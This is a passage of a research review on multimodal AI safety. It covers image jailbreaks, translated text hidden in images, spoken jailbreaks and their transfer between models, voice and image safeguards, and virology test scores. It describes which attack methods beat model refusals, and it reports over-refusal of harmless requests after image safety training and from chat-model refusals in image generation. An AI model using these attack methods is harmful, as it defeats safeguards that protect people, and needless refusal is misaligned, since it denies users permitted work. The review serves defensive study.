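| Combined harm: word replaced in a picture | 13% (8%) | 14% (17%) | 33% (59%) | 49% (19%) | 52% (30%) |
| Combined harm: picture riddle | 14% (40%) | 13% (25%) | 52% (68%) | 6% (no figure) | 30% (52%) |
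| Diagram: symbols with a key | 41% (11%) | 8% (6%) | 98% (89%) | 15% (15%) | 86% (87%) |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that text safety training does not automatically extend to pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, complied with requests written in the symbol code almost four times as often in pictures as in text. But disguising a request often matters more than moving it into an image. Across all six models, the picture version worked better in only 11 of 23 comparisons, and the riddles always worked better as text.

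The simplest harmful requests in images are written out as text, and some models now handle these well. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, found that such attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 73 percent on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open model. When the text was also mirrored, the rate rose to 81 percent on GPT-4o but only 2 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that used only screenshots of neatly printed requests would have missed GPT-4o's weakness.

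Other attacks change pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. The attacker usually needs access to a model's internal workings to calculate the changes. Earlier work cited by Azulay and colleagues found that one such image could get a model to comply with many harmful requests. Neither Azulay and colleagues nor Chen, Dawoud and colleagues measured pixel changes alone on current models. The nearest recent figures are for HADES, which in its full form combines such changes with harmful words and pictures. Its success rate ranged from 2 percent on GPT-5.2 to 32 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B.

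The combined-harm attacks in the table are a poor guide to ordinary cases, such as a request for an insulting caption for a photo of a colleague, because their pictures are built specifically to hide known harmful requests. An older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, covers 13 scenarios and pairs each request with a related picture. Attacks using its generated pictures succeeded 11 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 56 percent of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B. But according to Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, its text is itself harmful, so the benchmark does not isolate combined harm.

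OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images.

A text classifier that checks the model's answers can still catch many of these attacks. Azulay and colleagues ran a small one on the answers to prompts written in their symbol code, and it flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals.

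### Translated text in images

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested whether images and less common languages together weaken refusals. They drew three samples of 140 prompts from AttaQ, a public set of harmful prompts in seven categories, and machine-translated each prompt into six other languages. Each model received the prompts as plain text and as images of a single line of black type on white, with no other instruction. Both forms came with and without a well-known jailbreak in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the answers and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

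The table shows how the attack success rate changed between text and image, without the added jailbreak.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
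| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, translating the request barely raised the rate, and putting it in an image in English raised it only a little. Doing both raised it to as much as 32 percent. A team that tested translations only as text, and images only in English, would have missed most of the problem.

Derner and Batistič link the weakness to languages with less training data. Czech and Slovenian fit that explanation in all three models, but German does not. Although German is widely used, the rate for GPT-4.1 mini rose more in German than in Czech. Llama 4 Scout was safer with English images than with English text.

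Adding the jailbreak to the image often lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 mini, perhaps because the familiar wording triggered a refusal. With Slovenian images and no jailbreak, the model refused 54 percent of the prompts, gave harmful answers to 21 percent, and did neither for the remaining 25 percent.

The tests date from June 2025 and cover only languages written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers checked some of the translations and found them acceptable, but some translation errors probably affected the results.

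### Which property of the image matters

An image attack changes many things at once, so researchers cannot tell from its success rate why it works. In October 2026, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-Thinking. In each comparison, they kept the harmful instruction the same and changed only the image.

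The study measured four properties of each image: how many separate regions it has, how much fine detail it contains, whether its parts are photographs or computer-generated, and how closely it relates to the request. The study attributed an effect to one property only if the other three had not changed.

A basic check confirmed that the attack image increases harmful answers. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3 percent of requests without an image and to none that came with an unrelated harmless picture. It gave harmful answers to 28.4 percent of requests that came with a grid mixing pieces of the request with distracting pictures. The other models showed a similar pattern, with an exception on GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

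This need not conflict with the blank-image experiment, in which an empty picture could weaken refusals, because the direction of that effect depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B, which appears in both studies, became stricter when given the blank image.

Increasing the number of different distracting regions from one to nine had no detectable effect. The success rate stayed near 46 percent on Gemma-3-4B and rose from 18.5 to 22 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a change that could be due to chance. An earlier version suggested a large effect only because adding tiles to the grid also made the harmful text visible. The corrected test kept the number of tiles fixed, so the effect of tile count remains unknown.

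Fine detail was of little use for defence because a filter based on it could not reliably tell the tiles of an attack image from ordinary photographs.

Only the image's relevance to the request met the researchers' standard, and on only one of the five models. The researchers filled part of the grid with generated scenes that illustrated each request, then swapped the scenes between requests. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 17). The other four models showed no significant change, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 6 to 10 points. The swapped scenes still illustrated harmful requests, so the rate may have fallen because they made the model more cautious, not because they were irrelevant. A comparison with harmless generated scenes could settle this, but the researchers have not run one.

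An unplanned difference in layout had a larger effect. Two versions of the grid that differed in padding and borders succeeded 60 and 41 percent of the time on Gemma-3-4B. These rates are based on one answer per request, and the study's results depend on the AI judge, which differed from a second judge by up to 18 points. Still, a team should try several layouts of an attack before concluding that its model resists it.

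### Whether image attacks transfer between models

A jailbreak transfers if it works on models other than the one it was made for. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) put 1,445 harmful questions to 11 models and found that visual jailbreaks transferred less well than textual ones. GPT-4V also resisted attacks better than the open models. If visual jailbreaks still transferred less well, an attacker would often need to build new images for each target, which would make image attacks less of a threat than text attacks.

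The recent studies do not repeat that test, but their results give little support to the idea that image attacks work on only a few models. In tests by Azulay and colleagues, the symbol code succeeded on more than four-fifths of requests with three of the six models and on fewer than half with the other three. The text version of the code split the models the same way. Each attempt used a new set of symbols, so these rates measure how widely the method works, not whether a picture that works on one model also works on others.

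The older finding may still hold for pixel changes, which an attacker calculates using a particular model. It is less relevant to attacks that rely on a picture's meaning, because these could work on any model that understands the picture.

### Laboratory photos and the Virology Capabilities Test

In some requests, the scientific information is in the picture. A researcher whose cell culture has failed might photograph the dish and ask what went wrong. The typed question is harmless and the photo contains no words, so a text classifier that screens prompts has nothing to detect. A model that can diagnose the problem could also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus.

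SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measures this ability with its Virology Capabilities Test. The original test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, such as isolating viruses and finding out why an experiment failed. It focuses on methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, and leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with four statements would succeed about one time in 16.

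According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions in the July 2026 version of the test need an image.

In the original study, 36 expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on average. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, notes that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialties. It also notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, better than 94 percent of the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent and beat every expert. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done so.

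GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent in OpenAI's tests, above the company's warning level of 31 percent. The score rises to 63.1 percent if refusals count as correct, which implies that the model refused about 7 percent of the questions. OpenAI treats the result as one of several reasons to apply its safeguards for high biological risk.

These overall scores don't show how well the models read laboratory photos. *Reasoning4Sciences* mentions a study of 27 models in which the text-only questions already showed the main trends, so much of the improvement probably comes from knowledge and reasoning. Reflection AI reports that experts scored 21.1 percent on the 107 text-only questions in the newer version, close to the original average. The test's difficulty for people therefore does not seem to come from the images.

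Refusal training can offer only limited protection here, because a legitimate virologist might ask any of these questions. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused none of them when SecureBio tested it with the biological filters off. Whether a system should answer may depend on which organism is in the dish, and that information may appear only in the photo.

### Safety training with images and its effect on over-refusal

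The most direct way to repair refusals is to train the model on harmful requests that include images. VLGuard, an early training set of this kind, contains pictures, instructions and safe answers. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5 released with it. The "Clean" version, described earlier, was trained on filtered data. Training for the "Mixed" version also included VLGuard's safety examples.

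| Share of requests refused | Clean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, text only | 62% | 87% |
| Harmful, with blank image | 29% | 95% |
| Harmless, text only | 21% | 57% |
| Harmless, with blank image | 5% | 72% |

The Mixed version refused many more harmful requests, and a blank image now made it stricter instead of more permissive. But it also refused most of the harmless requests. Its separation d′ was 0.96 for text alone and 1.10 with the blank image, compared with 1.11 and 1.12 for the Clean version. On these requests, the safety examples made the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike without making it better at telling them apart, possibly because it learned to associate images themselves with refusal.

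The test exaggerates the effect on ordinary users because its harmless requests were written to sound risky. It also doesn't measure how well VLGuard serves its main purpose, since none of the requests depends on what a picture shows. Other researchers cited by Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained with VLGuard refused safe instructions more often when given a white image.

More recent training appears to be more selective. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuning VisionReasoner-7B moved harmful image requests from 0.08 to 0.49 on the scale from harmless to harmful text, but moved harmless ones only from 0.04 to 0.11. In Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful requests moved from 0.23 to 0.56 and harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25. These figures describe the models' internal activity, not how often they refused. The small shift in harmless requests could still make the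 models refuse some borderline requests.

Over-refusal with images also occurs in models that were not trained on VLGuard. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40 percent of the harmless requests as text and 74 percent with a blank image attached. A team can detect this with little extra work by rerunning its harmless and harmful text tests with a blank image. If refusals rise in both sets or fall in both sets, the model is reacting to the presence of an image, and further training should include both harmless and harmful requests with images.

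## Filtering live speech

Software can transcribe most speech accurately, so a team that adds a voice mode can keep using its text classifiers. But these classifiers can't check how something sounds, and in a live conversation the user may hear a sentence before any classifier has finished checking it.

### GPT-4o's safeguards in 2024

ChatGPT's first voice mode was a chain of separate models. The second, from 2024, used GPT-4o, a native speech model. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of GPT-4o from March to June that year.

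OpenAI ran its existing text classifier on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's. The system blocked answers in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI was stricter with erotic and violent speech, which it thought could be more evocative or harmful than the same words in writing. The system blocked the answer if the transcript of the user's request contained either kind.

Safeguards built for text did not cover the voice a model speaks in. OpenAI created preset voices with actors. In the later stages of training, every example answer was in the voice sampled in the model's instructions, so that the model learned to keep to that voice. As the model spoke, a separate classifier compared its speech with the chosen voice and ended the conversation if they didn't match.

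In English, this classifier had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96. The test clips included other preset voices, recordings of people, and cases in which the model had unintentionally used a voice from the prompt. OpenAI did not publish the number of clips, so it is unclear how far above zero the true miss rate could be. In other languages, recall was also 1.0 and precision 0.95, but OpenAI acknowledged that the system ended more of those conversations than necessary.

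OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. The model could still name a speaker when the words themselves identified the person. For example, it should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever reads it aloud, but refuse to name a celebrity reading a random sentence. Correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 percent between an early version and the released one, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70 to 83 percent. The measure of separation that Zhang and colleagues used for blank images, d′, rose from about 1.5 to 3.0, so the model had become better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, not just more cautious. It still refused about one in six of the permitted questions.

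A related rule covered guesses about the speaker. The model was supposed to refuse to judge a person's intelligence from a recording but could give a hedged answer about an accent. It handled such requests correctly 84 percent of the time, up from 60 percent.

For copyright reasons, OpenAI built filters to detect and block music in the model's output. OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing at all during the first limited trial of the voice mode.

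### What a transcript leaves out

Tone is the most obvious thing lost when speech is transcribed for a text filter. The same sentence can be a joke or a threat, depending on how somebody says it. GPT-4o's testers got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, and they worried that an emotional delivery would make these more convincing.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was on more than 3,800 people in the United States. Recordings of the model shifted listeners' political preferences 78 percent as much as recordings of a person did. Live conversations with the model had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the model's effect had almost disappeared. These results suggest that GPT-4o's voice was no more persuasive than a human one. They don't show whether its words were more persuasive aloud than in writing, which a developer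 would need to know before applying the same limits to speech and text.

Transcription also removes most information about who is speaking. In a transcript, the VoxSafeBench request about drilling holes in a wall reads the same whether a child or an adult makes it. A text classifier also cannot detect a change of speaker in the model's output, which is why GPT-4o needed a voice classifier.

Transcripts also omit sounds other than speech. OpenAI warned that its transcript-based scoring would miss any background noises or sound effects in a model's audio. Among non-speech sounds, it described a filter only for music. A team whose model can produce a wider range of sounds would have to decide which ones its policy forbids and then collect recordings of them, because text test sets contain none.

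### Why live speech is hard to stop

At 150 words a minute, a voice model speaks 2.5 words a second. If a check takes one second, the user hears another 2.5 words before the system cuts the sound. A developer can reduce this by holding back the audio for a moment before playing it:

extra words heard = 2.5 × (d − b),

where d is the checking delay in seconds and b is the time for which the system holds the audio, up to d. With a checking delay of 1.5 seconds and no hold, the user hears almost four extra words. Holding the audio for 1.5 seconds prevents this but adds 1.5 seconds to the start of every reply. GPT-4o answered in 0.32 seconds on average, so harmless users would wait more than five times as long.

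How much it matters that a listener hears a few words before a filter stops the speech depends on the type of harm. Four words of a long laboratory procedure are of little use to an attacker, so a filter that blocks the rest prevents most of the harm. But the same number of words in a stolen voice may be enough to convince a parent that their child is in trouble, and sexual remarks to a minor do harm as soon as they are heard. In these cases, a developer has more reason to accept a delay before the audio plays, or to rely on training that keeps the model from producing the words at all.

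Part of the checking delay comes from transcription. A speech recogniser may need the next word before it can finalise the previous one, and a classifier may need most of a sentence before the meaning is clear. The problem is greater in a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time, because the conversation has no clear turns.

OpenAI's GPT-Live became the default for ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that parts of the company's safety infrastructure still need separate messages from the user and the assistant. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who is speaking and divide the conversation into messages. The text, timing and speaker of the newest message can all change as more speech arrives. An "mm-hmm" from the assistant while the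 user is talking usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a longer interjection often should.

Finalising a message too early breaks the record into fragments, while waiting too long delays everything that depends on the transcript. The system therefore keeps both a provisional transcript, which it can revise, and a final record. A safety check on the provisional transcript would be faster, but it could act on a misheard word or attribute words to the wrong speaker. Checking the final record would reduce these mistakes, but the result might come after the user has heard the answer.

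False alarms also add up over a long conversation. Suppose a classifier checks the audio once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. A ten-minute conversation has 600 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 6 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring checks cover much of the same speech and their errors tend to occur together. Still, a classifier that looks very accurate on single clips could cut off a noticeable share of harmless calls.

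### GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live

In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that other companies can build into their products. The announcement, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), describes classifiers that monitor each session and can halt a conversation that breaks the rules on harmful content. Developers can add their own checks. The announcement includes scores for reasoning and following instructions but none for safety.

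OpenAI has published much more about GPT-Live, which has a full version for paying users and a smaller one, GPT-Live-1 mini, for free users. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that combines safeguards from OpenAI's text models with new ones for speech.

GPT-Live inherits the safety training methods OpenAI uses for its main models, along with the same monitoring, human review and account enforcement. It also passes difficult questions to a text model, originally GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits for the result. OpenAI calls this delegation. The text model's own safety training and safeguards apply to the delegated work.

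This arrangement restores some advantages of the older chain of models. OpenAI judged that neither version of GPT-Live, working alone, could plausibly reach the company's High capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. The more dangerous knowledge is in the text model, behind safeguards that OpenAI designed for text. GPT-Live also has no tools of its own and cannot run code, which limits the cyber risk. OpenAI said it would reassess the safeguards before giving it more tools.

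The protection is less certain in other companies' products. Developers have been able to use GPT-Live-1 since September 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they can pair it with a text model from another company. Answers delegated to that model then have whatever safeguards it has. GPT-Live-1 also supplies transcripts of both sides of the conversation and can mark the boundaries between turns, so developers can attach their own text classifiers without building a transcription system.

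The main new safeguard is a wider choice of responses to a violation. GPT-4o's system could block an answer or end the conversation. GPT-Live's system checks what the user and the model say during the conversation, and it can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or show sources of help on the screen. It ends the conversation only in higher-risk cases. A mild response disrupts a harmless user's conversation much less than ending it would, so the system can act on weaker evidence.

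For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI added automated monitors that may interrupt or end a call when a conversation seems dangerous. They can also make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it. To protect teenagers, the company trained age-appropriate behaviour into the model and lets parents with linked accounts turn off voice conversations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

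### Test results for GPT-Live

OpenAI built two new sets of spoken tests and used them to compare GPT-Live with the models behind the previous voice mode. One set uses recordings from users who had agreed to share them, after steps to remove personal information. The other uses difficult requests that OpenAI generated from its written safety policies and converted to speech. The table shows the scores for the full version and its predecessor, where higher scores mean safer behaviour.

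| Type of request | User recordings: previous model | User recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: previous model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
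| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Illicit behaviour is the row most relevant to misuse, and its score improved greatly. The smaller model improved by a similar amount, from 0.60 to 0.94 on user recordings and from 0.63 to 0.97 on synthetic speech. The fall in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant.

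However, the tests favour the new models, because OpenAI built the first set around cases in which the previous models had not responded ideally. If two models each fail on 10 percent of requests and their failures are unrelated, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give that model a score of 0 and the second about 0.90, even though they are equally safe overall. The effect is smaller in OpenAI's set, since the previous models did well on much of it, but it probably accounts for some of the improvement. The scores are also a poor measure of how often GPT-Live behaves safely in ordinary use, because the requests are deliberately hard.

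OpenAI regards the two sets as complementary. The synthetic requests cover rare dangers clearly, while real users are often ambiguous, talk for longer and keep pushing after a refusal. So good results on synthetic speech alone may not carry over to real conversations.

Neither set has a category for how an answer sounds. Testers checked some audio risks by hand, including childlike voices, impersonation, identifying speakers, and distorted audio. They worked with the live checks turned off, starting with a version that had no safety training, so their findings are about the model itself. The system card gives no precision, recall or reaction time for the live checks. The GPT-4o voice classifier is still the better-documented example of a filter on live sound.

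The scores above apply to the models from July. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate system card for a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1.

### Voice cloning

Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular person, often from a short recording. Criminals can use it to impersonate a relative or an employer, and propagandists can use it to fake statements by a politician. OpenAI gave the example of a user who uploads a clip of someone and asks GPT-4o for a speech in that person's voice. A native speech model may be able to do this without a special cloning tool, because the same network processes the recording and generates the answer.

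OpenAI allowed only its preset voices, so the classifier just has to check whether the speech matches the preset the user selected. This is much easier than recognising everyone who might be impersonated, which would require a sample of every person's voice. The same check covers deliberate cloning and accidental imitation of the user.

ChatGPT still has only preset voices, and OpenAI says GPT-Live has safeguards against imitating real people. GPT-Live already complied with the company's policy on cloning and impersonation in the tests without live checks, so OpenAI focused further work on areas such as sexual content and self-harm.

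Businesses that use GPT-Live-1 in their own products can apply for a custom voice, and OpenAI decides which customers are eligible. If a customer obtained approval for a voice copied from someone who had not consented, speech in that voice would pass a check against approved voices. Preventing this depends on checking the customer and the speaker's consent before the model generates any speech.

Fraudsters can also use an approved voice. GPT-Live-1 can make and answer phone calls, and a caller who claims to be from a bank doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular. The voice classifier can't detect this kind of fraud, but a transcript may reveal it. OpenAI forbids deception in its usage policies and requires developers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

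Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also added SynthID, a watermark in the sound that a public verification tool can detect, to supported audio from GPT-Live. The watermark could help a bank or journalist establish later that a recording came from OpenAI's models. It does not warn the person who answers the phone, and it provides no evidence about recordings from other companies' cloning tools.

### Spoken jailbreaks

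An attacker can try to get a harmful answer from a voice model by manipulating sound, for example by changing the speed or emotion of a recording. A simpler approach is to have a speech synthesiser read aloud a jailbreak that works in text. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on four open models and a version of GPT-4o that accepts audio.

The team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten types of misuse. It applied three existing text jailbreak methods, both typed and converted to speech, and four that other researchers had designed for audio. An automated score from 0 to 1 measured how specific and convincing each harmful answer was, so it is not an attack success rate.

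The table shows results for plain requests, PAP, and the best of the four audio methods on each model. PAP is a text method that had the highest average score when spoken.

| Type of attack | GPT-4o audio | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | InteractiveOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, typed | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Plain request, spoken | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
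| PAP, typed | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| PAP, spoken | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Best method made for audio | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On four of the five models, spoken PAP scored higher than any method made for audio, although its lead on Qwen3-Omni was small for a test of 100 requests. The other two text methods did worse. Averaged over all models, the three spoken text jailbreaks scored 0.45, 0.61 and 0.70, and the four audio methods scored 0.23, 0.24, 0.62 and 0.62. Spoken text jailbreaks match or beat the audio methods in most comparisons.

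The two audio methods that scored 0.62 also need the attacker to type part of the attack, which isn't possible with a product that accepts only speech. To test the speech-only case, the team developed text jailbreaks on Qwen3-Omni, kept the successful ones and played them as speech to the other four models. These jailbreaks scored between 0.48 and 0.71 on average, against 0.21 and 0.27 for the two methods that need only audio. An attacker can therefore prepare a jailbreak on an open model and use it by voice on another.

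Chen, Yu and colleagues offer an explanation that reconciles these results with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech. Developers train these models to represent a spoken sentence in much the same way as the typed one, so that they can answer it equally well. If a model's internal states are nearly the same for speech and text, its behaviour should be too, whether it refuses or complies.

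The team expressed this as a limit on how far the two can differ:

|P_audio(U) − P_text(U)| ≤ √(δ/2).

Here U is any set of answers, such as all harmful ones, and P is the probability that the model's answer is in that set. The quantity δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the internal states for speech differ from those for text. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the limit is informative only when δ is below 2.

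In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence for the jailbreak method PAP was 0.02, which allows the text and speech scores to differ by up to √0.01, or 0.1. They differed by 0.09. For a second method, AutoDAN-Turbo, the divergence was 0.22, which allows a difference of up to 0.33, and the scores differed by 0.25. The third method, ReNeLLM, relies heavily on formatting that a synthesiser cannot read aloud properly. Its divergence was 3.33, too large for the formula to give a useful limit, and its score fell from 0.62 in text to 0.36 in speech.

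The same explanation fits InteractiveOmni, where all three divergences were above 3 and the spoken jailbreaks were much weaker than the typed ones. But the divergences are approximate and were estimated for only two of the five models, so they support the explanation without proving that similar internal states caused the attacks to carry over.

If U is instead the set of refusals, the formula limits how much refusal can change between text and speech. OpenAI's comparison used spoken versions of its existing safety tests, while this study added jailbreaks that already worked against the models in text. The GPT-4o column in the table shows that refusal training carried over to speech along with its weaknesses. The model resisted plain requests in both text and speech, and its answers to PAP were similarly harmful in both.

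Models don't respond to typed and spoken requests in exactly the same way, even when the requests are plain. Averaged over the five models, the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10 percent for typed requests to 26 percent for spoken ones. The harm score barely changed, so most of the additional answers must have contained little harmful detail. VoxSafeBench found a more serious gap with Gemini 3 Pro, which leaked secrets far more often in speech than in text. A developer can't assume that every refusal carries over from text to speech just because the most obvious ones do.

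Spoken text jailbreaks may be easier to filter than their scores suggest. A synthesiser reads them clearly, so transcription should recover most of the original wording, and a text classifier trained on the same jailbreaks could then recognise them. The study measured the models' answers and did not test this defence, but a team can test it with spoken versions of its own text jailbreaks. Such a test matters more as models improve, because spoken ReNeLLM jailbreaks still scored 0.74 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.69 on GPT-4o, the two most capable models in the study, though they were much less effective than the text versions on the other three.

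## Filtering generated images

Unlike a spoken answer, a generated picture has no transcript for a text classifier to check, and its prompt describes only part of what it shows. Developers of image models therefore check the finished picture as well as the request. OpenAI has published results for three versions of its image tool: 4o image generation (March 2025), ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026).

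### Why an acceptable prompt can produce a violating image

The prompt "a battlefield at dusk" leaves open how many wounded soldiers are in view and how severe their wounds look. The model fills in these details, and the image may be gorier than the policy allows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) notes that generated images typically contain many details that the prompt did not specify. OpenAI was discussing the sex and race of people in the images, but the same applies to blood, nudity or a hateful symbol on a wall.

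The details missing from a prompt can also include dangerous information. A user can ask for a labelled diagram of a process without knowing how it works, and the model supplies the steps. The diagram can then be dangerous even though nothing in the prompt is. OpenAI listed this among the new risks of 4o image generation, which handled text and diagrams well enough that it could have produced instructions for making weapons without safeguards.

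The meaning of a request to edit a photo depends on the photo. An instruction to put somebody in a prison uniform may be a joke about the user's own picture, but it is a smear if the picture shows a politician and the result looks real. This is another case of combined harm, but it is easier to handle in one respect than a harmful question about a photo, because the harm ends up in a single new picture that the system can inspect before the user gets it.

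Some abuse shows in neither the prompt nor the image. OpenAI warns that users may find ways to bully someone that only the victim would recognise. Filters can do little about this, so OpenAI asks people to report it.

### Refusals that depend on words

Refusal training in text can also leave a model able to draw what it has learned to refuse. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found that models that handle text and images together can often draw things they cannot describe. The team asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6 percent of the points on a checklist, while the descriptions failed 45 percent. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details rather than omissions.

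The researchers then trained two small open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people by name. The models usually gave each person the right eyes, hair and accessories. But when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the same features, the answers were barely better than guesses. The training had changed only the language part of each model, so that part had learned the features that the models failed to put into words.

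To test what this means for safeguards, the team used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. It trained Janus-Pro to connect such pictures with a rare expression. It then trained the model on text alone to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including deliberately misspelled ones. Harmless requests in the training data kept the model from refusing everything.

The trained model refused 89 percent of requests that used the ordinary word, 24 percent of those that used the rare expression, and none of the harmless requests. These are averages over three training runs, which varied considerably, but the rare expression led to fewer refusals in every run. The model could still draw feet when the researchers ran it in its standard image mode, which starts a picture at once and leaves no chance to refuse, so the training had attached a refusal to certain words without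 removing the ability.

The 24 percent figure is weak evidence about commercial products, since the team used one small model and planted the weakness deliberately. Part of the effect may also come from the model failing to recognise a synonym, which could happen in a text-only model too. Whatever the cause, checking the finished picture would help, because that check does not depend on the user's wording.

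### The layers in 4o image generation

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models were separate image generators, but 4o image generation is part of GPT-4o, the same model that responds to the user. The first safeguard is therefore the chat model's refusal training, through which it can decline to start the image tool.

If the tool starts, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can stop the process before the model generates an image. The output layer then checks the generated image with classifiers for child abuse material and with a multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. The reasoning model can block an image before the user sees it. Users who OpenAI believes are under 18 face stricter limits.

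OpenAI also uses software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to compare every uploaded picture with known abuse material. A Thorn classifier checks both uploads and generated pictures for new abuse material. OpenAI rejects and reports confirmed matches and bans the account.

Another classifier sorts uploads into those with no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97 percent of the realistic children, with a precision of 80 percent. The set had 1,113 such images, so the classifier must have labelled about 1,350 images "child", about 270 of them wrongly. OpenAI deliberately accepted these errors by having the classifier treat doubtful cases as children. The errors mainly affect young-looking adults who want to edit their own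 photos. Precision may be lower in practice, because children are probably rarer among ordinary uploads than in the test.

Checking the picture also allows a more detailed policy. OpenAI tried to prevent DALL·E from making any image of a public figure, but it allowed 4o image generation to depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It still blocked pictures of them that broke other rules, such as those against erotic or hateful images. It kept a simpler rule for art, under which the model refused requests for the style of a living artist.

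### What chat refusals add and what they cost

OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals. It measured the share of cases with no violating output and the share of permitted requests that the system did not refuse. The test material came from attacks by outside testers, conversations that OpenAI generated automatically to probe each policy, and text prompts that reflect real use.

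| Test material | Safe: filters only | Safe: with chat refusals | Not wrongly refused: filters only | Not wrongly refused: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated attacks | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the outside testers' material, refusals by the chat model cut violations from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. For every 1,000 requests of each kind, that means 16 fewer violating outputs and 85 more permitted requests refused. The tradeoff is probably this poor because the chat model has to judge an image before it exists, while the output layer can check the finished image.

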